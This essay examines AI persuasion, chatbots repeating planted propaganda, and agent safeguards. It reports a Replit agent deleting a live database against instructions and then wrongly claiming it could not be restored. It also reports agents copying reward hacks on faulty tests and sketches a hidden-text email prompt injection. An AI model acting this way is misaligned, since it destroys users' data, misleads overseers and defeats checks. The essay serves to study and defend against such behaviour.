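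People are poor at noticing these falsehoods. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI models competed with human persuaders, including 56 debaters who had each reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The models beat the debaters by 4.6 points, although the debaters had chosen the issues and been paid to prepare. The models' advantage disappeared when the researchers limited them to messages as short and slow as a debater's, which cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. The share of claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether people thought their partner had lied. In Mercier's theory, people weigh the reasons they hear. Perhaps these people did, but they could not have checked 37 claims during a 14-minute chat.

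AI's ability to argue can also correct errors. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, had 2,190 believers in conspiracy theories discuss their reasons with GPT-4 Turbo, which answered with counterevidence. Belief fell by about 20%, and the effect was still there two months later. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the model's claims true and none false.

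The result held up when Costello, Pennycook and Rand repeated the experiment with 2,193 Americans, varying one feature at a time (*Just the Facts*, 2026). In one study, belief fell by 14.6 points out of 100, compared with 1.4 points among people who chatted about something unrelated, but only 23% of those who had leaned towards the theory ended up leaning against it. In the other study, belief fell by 10.9 points after the standard conversation but by only 3.8 when the AI had to persuade without facts or reasoned arguments. Warning people that the AI would try to change their minds made no detectable difference. This suggests that corrections can work even when people know their purpose, but also that a label saying "this chatbot is trying to persuade you" probably won't protect people.

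*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory. A version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against the theory and raised it by 13.6 when it argued for it, even though evidence against a conspiracy theory is usually easier to find. The standard version did about the same. Participants also rated the misleading arguments as stronger than the honest ones.

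Two remedies worked in these experiments. A second conversation, which told people that the AI had misled them and rebutted its false claims, left them believing the theory less than they had at the start. Instructing the model to use only accurate arguments cut the increase in belief to 4.6 points without weakening its case against conspiracy theories. Some increase remained because a model can also mislead people by selecting true facts. Companies can build in a similar limit. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theory even when told to promote it, and lowered belief by 14 points, while Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised it by 16 to 23.

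Correction therefore still works, but only if someone knows it is needed. The researchers knew which participants they had misled. When a politician makes a false claim on television, opponents can hear it and reply, but they can't hear what a chatbot tells a voter in private. Limits built into the model, like spam filters, protect users who have learned nothing, but they don't bind people who train their own models. In the 2025 political experiments, extra training made a small, freely available model about as persuasive as one version of GPT-4o.

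The practical danger may be smaller than these effects suggest. The researchers paid people to take part, and most voters won't spend 15 minutes arguing about housing policy with a chatbot. Opinions of famous politicians also seem harder to move. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes a study in which a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters only 3.9 points towards her. Most of the effect also fades. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted people again after five to ten months, it had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9.

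This supports the optimists' argument that limited attention protects people. But the optimists also assumed that reaching voters costs money, and a company with a popular chatbot doesn't have to pay for an audience. Its users come back every day with questions, so repeated conversations could renew an effect that fades.

### Pages planted for chatbots

A chatbot can pick up a planted falsehood from its training data or from a web search. When it searches, it reads a handful of pages and bases its reply on them. A manipulator therefore needs pages that the search will return, but those pages can look absurd to a human visitor.

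The best-known attempt is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that the American Sunlight Project, a research group, warned that the network seemed to be aimed at chatbots more than at people. The network published 3.6 million articles in 2024 to spread 207 false claims, according to NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology*.

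Researchers disagree about how well this works. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated the network's false claims in 33% of their answers. *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, an academic audit from April 2025, collected 416 answers by asking four chatbots 13 questions several times each. Only 5% of the answers supported a false claim. About 8% cited a Pravda site, and most of those either disputed the claim or warned that it was unverified.

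The academic audit criticises NewsGuard for not publishing its full list of questions, and for using obscure ones designed to get past the chatbots' safeguards. NewsGuard replies that some people do ask leading questions, and that propagandists try to get false answers. That is a fair defence of the questions, but it means the 33% doesn't measure how often an ordinary user would be misled. The academic figure doesn't either, because it is based on 13 questions.

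Nearly all the Pravda citations in the academic audit came in answers to narrow questions that reliable outlets had not covered. Such gaps, called data voids, also misled people who searched for "engineered famine". Data voids probably explain much of the disagreement between audits. Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on subjects with little or no mainstream coverage, and both repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of answers. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), reporters and NewsGuard researchers wrote 30 questions about recent false stories from Russia, China and Iran. NPR concluded that the chatbots did "surprisingly well".

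A made-up example shows how much the choice of questions can change an audit's result. Suppose a chatbot repeats a planted claim 70% of the time when a question falls into a data void, and never otherwise. An audit in which half the questions fall into voids will find a rate of 35%. If only one in 1,000 of the public's questions does, the rate in ordinary use is 0.07%. Most users would never notice a problem, but a service that answers 100 million questions a day would repeat planted claims in 70,000 of its answers.

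The defences resemble those used in email and search. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) reports that the developers of one European model removed the Pravda sites and others under EU sanctions from its training text. The Global Disinformation Index suggests a constantly updated list of sites for chatbots to exclude, like an email blocklist.

Manipulators also adapt as spammers did. The Decoder reported that after Microsoft's Copilot stopped quoting Pravda sites in March 2025, it began citing the network's posts on VK, a Russian social media platform. Others place false stories on respectable-looking websites that there is no obvious reason to block. The British think tank Demos highlighted this method in July 2026, after examining 3,000 answers from five models about claims by a sanctioned Russian propaganda group. According to the Ukrainian site InternetUA, about one in six answers supported the claims,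 and another 31% used them without mentioning their origin.

Progress can also reverse. In seven audits up to February 2026, Claude cited Russian state-affiliated sources in 4% of answers to typical questions, but a later audit by NewsGuard found a sharp increase. Like spam filtering, keeping these sources out of answers has to continue as long as people try to manipulate the results.

The comparison with search spam is weaker for what the user sees. Shah and Bender warned that a blended answer hides which site each piece of information came from. Links help only the few people who open them, and *Cited Web Sources in LLM Answers about Brands* (2026) cautions that the displayed sources are not a complete record of what the model retrieved.

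Unlike a list of links, a chatbot can tell the user that a claim is false, as 52% of answers did in the Demos study. Someone who asks about a well-known hoax may therefore be safer with a chatbot than with a search engine. But if no reliable outlet has covered the subject, the chatbot has no reliable source to check the planted page against, and the best answer it could give is "I don't know."

### An agent that deleted a database

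In July 2025 the technology entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing a coding agent made by Replit when it deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin could read about the mistake only after the data was gone. Fortune (2025) reported that the deletion happened during a "code freeze", when nothing was supposed to change, and that the agent had explicit instructions not to proceed without human approval.

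The agent then made a second error, telling Lemkin that it was impossible to restore the database. Lemkin tried anyway and got the data back. The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation said users could return to an earlier version, including any database changes. A user who trusted the agent might have given up. Lemkin told Fortune that the lesson was to challenge what the agent said. He learned this from unusually quick and painful feedback.

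Replit also changed the tool. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that it would automatically keep the development database separate from the live one, improve the restore function, and add a planning-only mode for the agent. Separating the databases is probably the most useful of these changes, because it works even if the agent ignores its instructions. A few days later the software engineer Vanlightly came across another case, in which an agent from Google deleted a user's files. Two incidents don't establish how often agents do this, but they show that one company's fixes don't protect the users of another company's agent.

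Agents can also do harm by following the wrong person's instructions. An LLM receives both its owner's request and the emails or web pages it reads as text, and it has no completely reliable way to distinguish its owner's instructions from ones that someone has hidden in that material. Suppose a woman asks her agent to summarise her unread email, and one message contains an instruction, in white letters on a white background, to forward her latest bank statement to an outside address. She sees a blank space, but the agent reads the instruction and may follow it.

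Developers train models to ignore such instructions, and they can scan incoming text for them. This is similar to spam filtering, but a missed message can do more harm. If a filter stops 99% of 500 hostile messages, five get through. Ordinary spam still has to fool a person, and most people will delete it, but an agent may carry out hidden instructions in all five messages without its owner seeing any of them.

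### Errors that agents copy from each other

Many companies now run agents in teams, so one agent can copy another's mistake. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with several tests, one of them faulty, so no correct program could pass them all. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy a test. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the faulty test, or report the fault.

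When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. When they could see a shared record that marked a teammate's cheat as accepted, 94% did. In networks of 256 agents where nothing had been marked as accepted, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

This undermines the common safeguard of having several agents do the same task and comparing their results. If 16 agents work separately and 7% cheat, about one will give an answer that stands out. If one cheats first and 94% of the others copy it, about 15 of the 16 will agree, and the honest answer will look wrong.

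In one experiment an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw the cheat in the record cheated too. Wikipedia also keeps rejected edits in a public history, but they do little harm there because few people use it to learn how to write an article. Agents, however, use the record of earlier work as a guide. Vaid suggests testing whether it helps to hide rejected cheats from the agents while keeping the full log for human investigators.

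Warnings worked better when they came early. After an honest agent pointed out the faulty test in the team's chat, 20% of agents cheated if nobody had yet accepted the cheat, but 82% did if the system had already accepted it. In another experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated when nobody warned them, 12 did after one warning, and 2 did after two.

The results depend heavily on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, and in most cases Vaid planted the first cheat. The habit didn't always last, as every agent in the large networks followed the rules on the next problem. The experiments are strong evidence that agents' errors can be linked, but they don't measure how often this happens in ordinary work.

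### Permissions, undo and confirmation

People who think society can cope with agents have a good argument that agents can have the same controls as Wikipedia and banks. Wikipedia lets strangers change its articles because anyone can undo the damage. Banks let customers move money because they limit transfers, keep records and can sometimes freeze a payment. None of these controls requires anyone to recognise a false statement.

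Limiting an agent's permissions is the most dependable safeguard, because it works before harm occurs and doesn't need anyone's attention. An agent that reads email from strangers doesn't need to be able to send files outside the company, and an agent that tests code doesn't need the password to the live database. But each restriction makes the agent less useful, so people will be tempted to remove it, especially after months without an accident.

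Undo works well for documents, code and databases, as long as the agent can't delete the backups too. It works for a fraudulent bank transfer only until the criminal moves the money on. It doesn't work for a confidential file that has reached a stranger, and hardly ever works for a cryptocurrency payment. A reversible action can also have consequences that can't be undone. If an agent enters the wrong price in an online shop overnight, the owner can correct it in the morning, but 300 customers may already have placed orders that the shop has to honour or cancel. Somebody also has to notice the mistake, which is why agents need logs. Wikipedia's edit history is useful partly because volunteers read it.

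The usual safeguard for irreversible actions is to make the agent ask first. This helps only if people read the request, and the evidence from older software is not encouraging. In *Android Permissions* (2012), Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues found that only 17% of the people they studied paid attention to the list of permissions when installing a phone app. Only 3% of those they surveyed correctly answered three questions about what the permissions meant.

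Design makes a large difference, though. Devdatta Akhawe and Felt analysed more than 25 million browser warnings in *Alice in Warningland* (2013). People ignored 70% of Chrome's warnings about a website's security certificate but only a third of Firefox's, and they ignored no more than a quarter of either browser's warnings about malware and phishing. These studies are old, and an agent's request isn't quite the same as a browser warning. The user has asked for the work and wants it finished, which may well make them quicker to approve.

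How often an agent asks for approval also matters. Suppose it asks 50 times a day and one request in 1,000 is harmful. Its owner will get about one harmful request every 20 working days, along with 999 harmless ones, and will probably have stopped reading them long before the harmful one arrives. If only two of the 50 daily actions are irreversible and the agent asks only about those, the owner will get 40 requests in the same period and might read them.

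The agent shouldn't word the request alone, because it may describe the action wrongly if it has misunderstood its task or is following a hidden instruction. Lemkin's agent was wrong about whether its deletion was reversible. Ordinary software can instead show the owner the exact file, amount or recipient, much as banks display the name on an account before a customer sends money to it.
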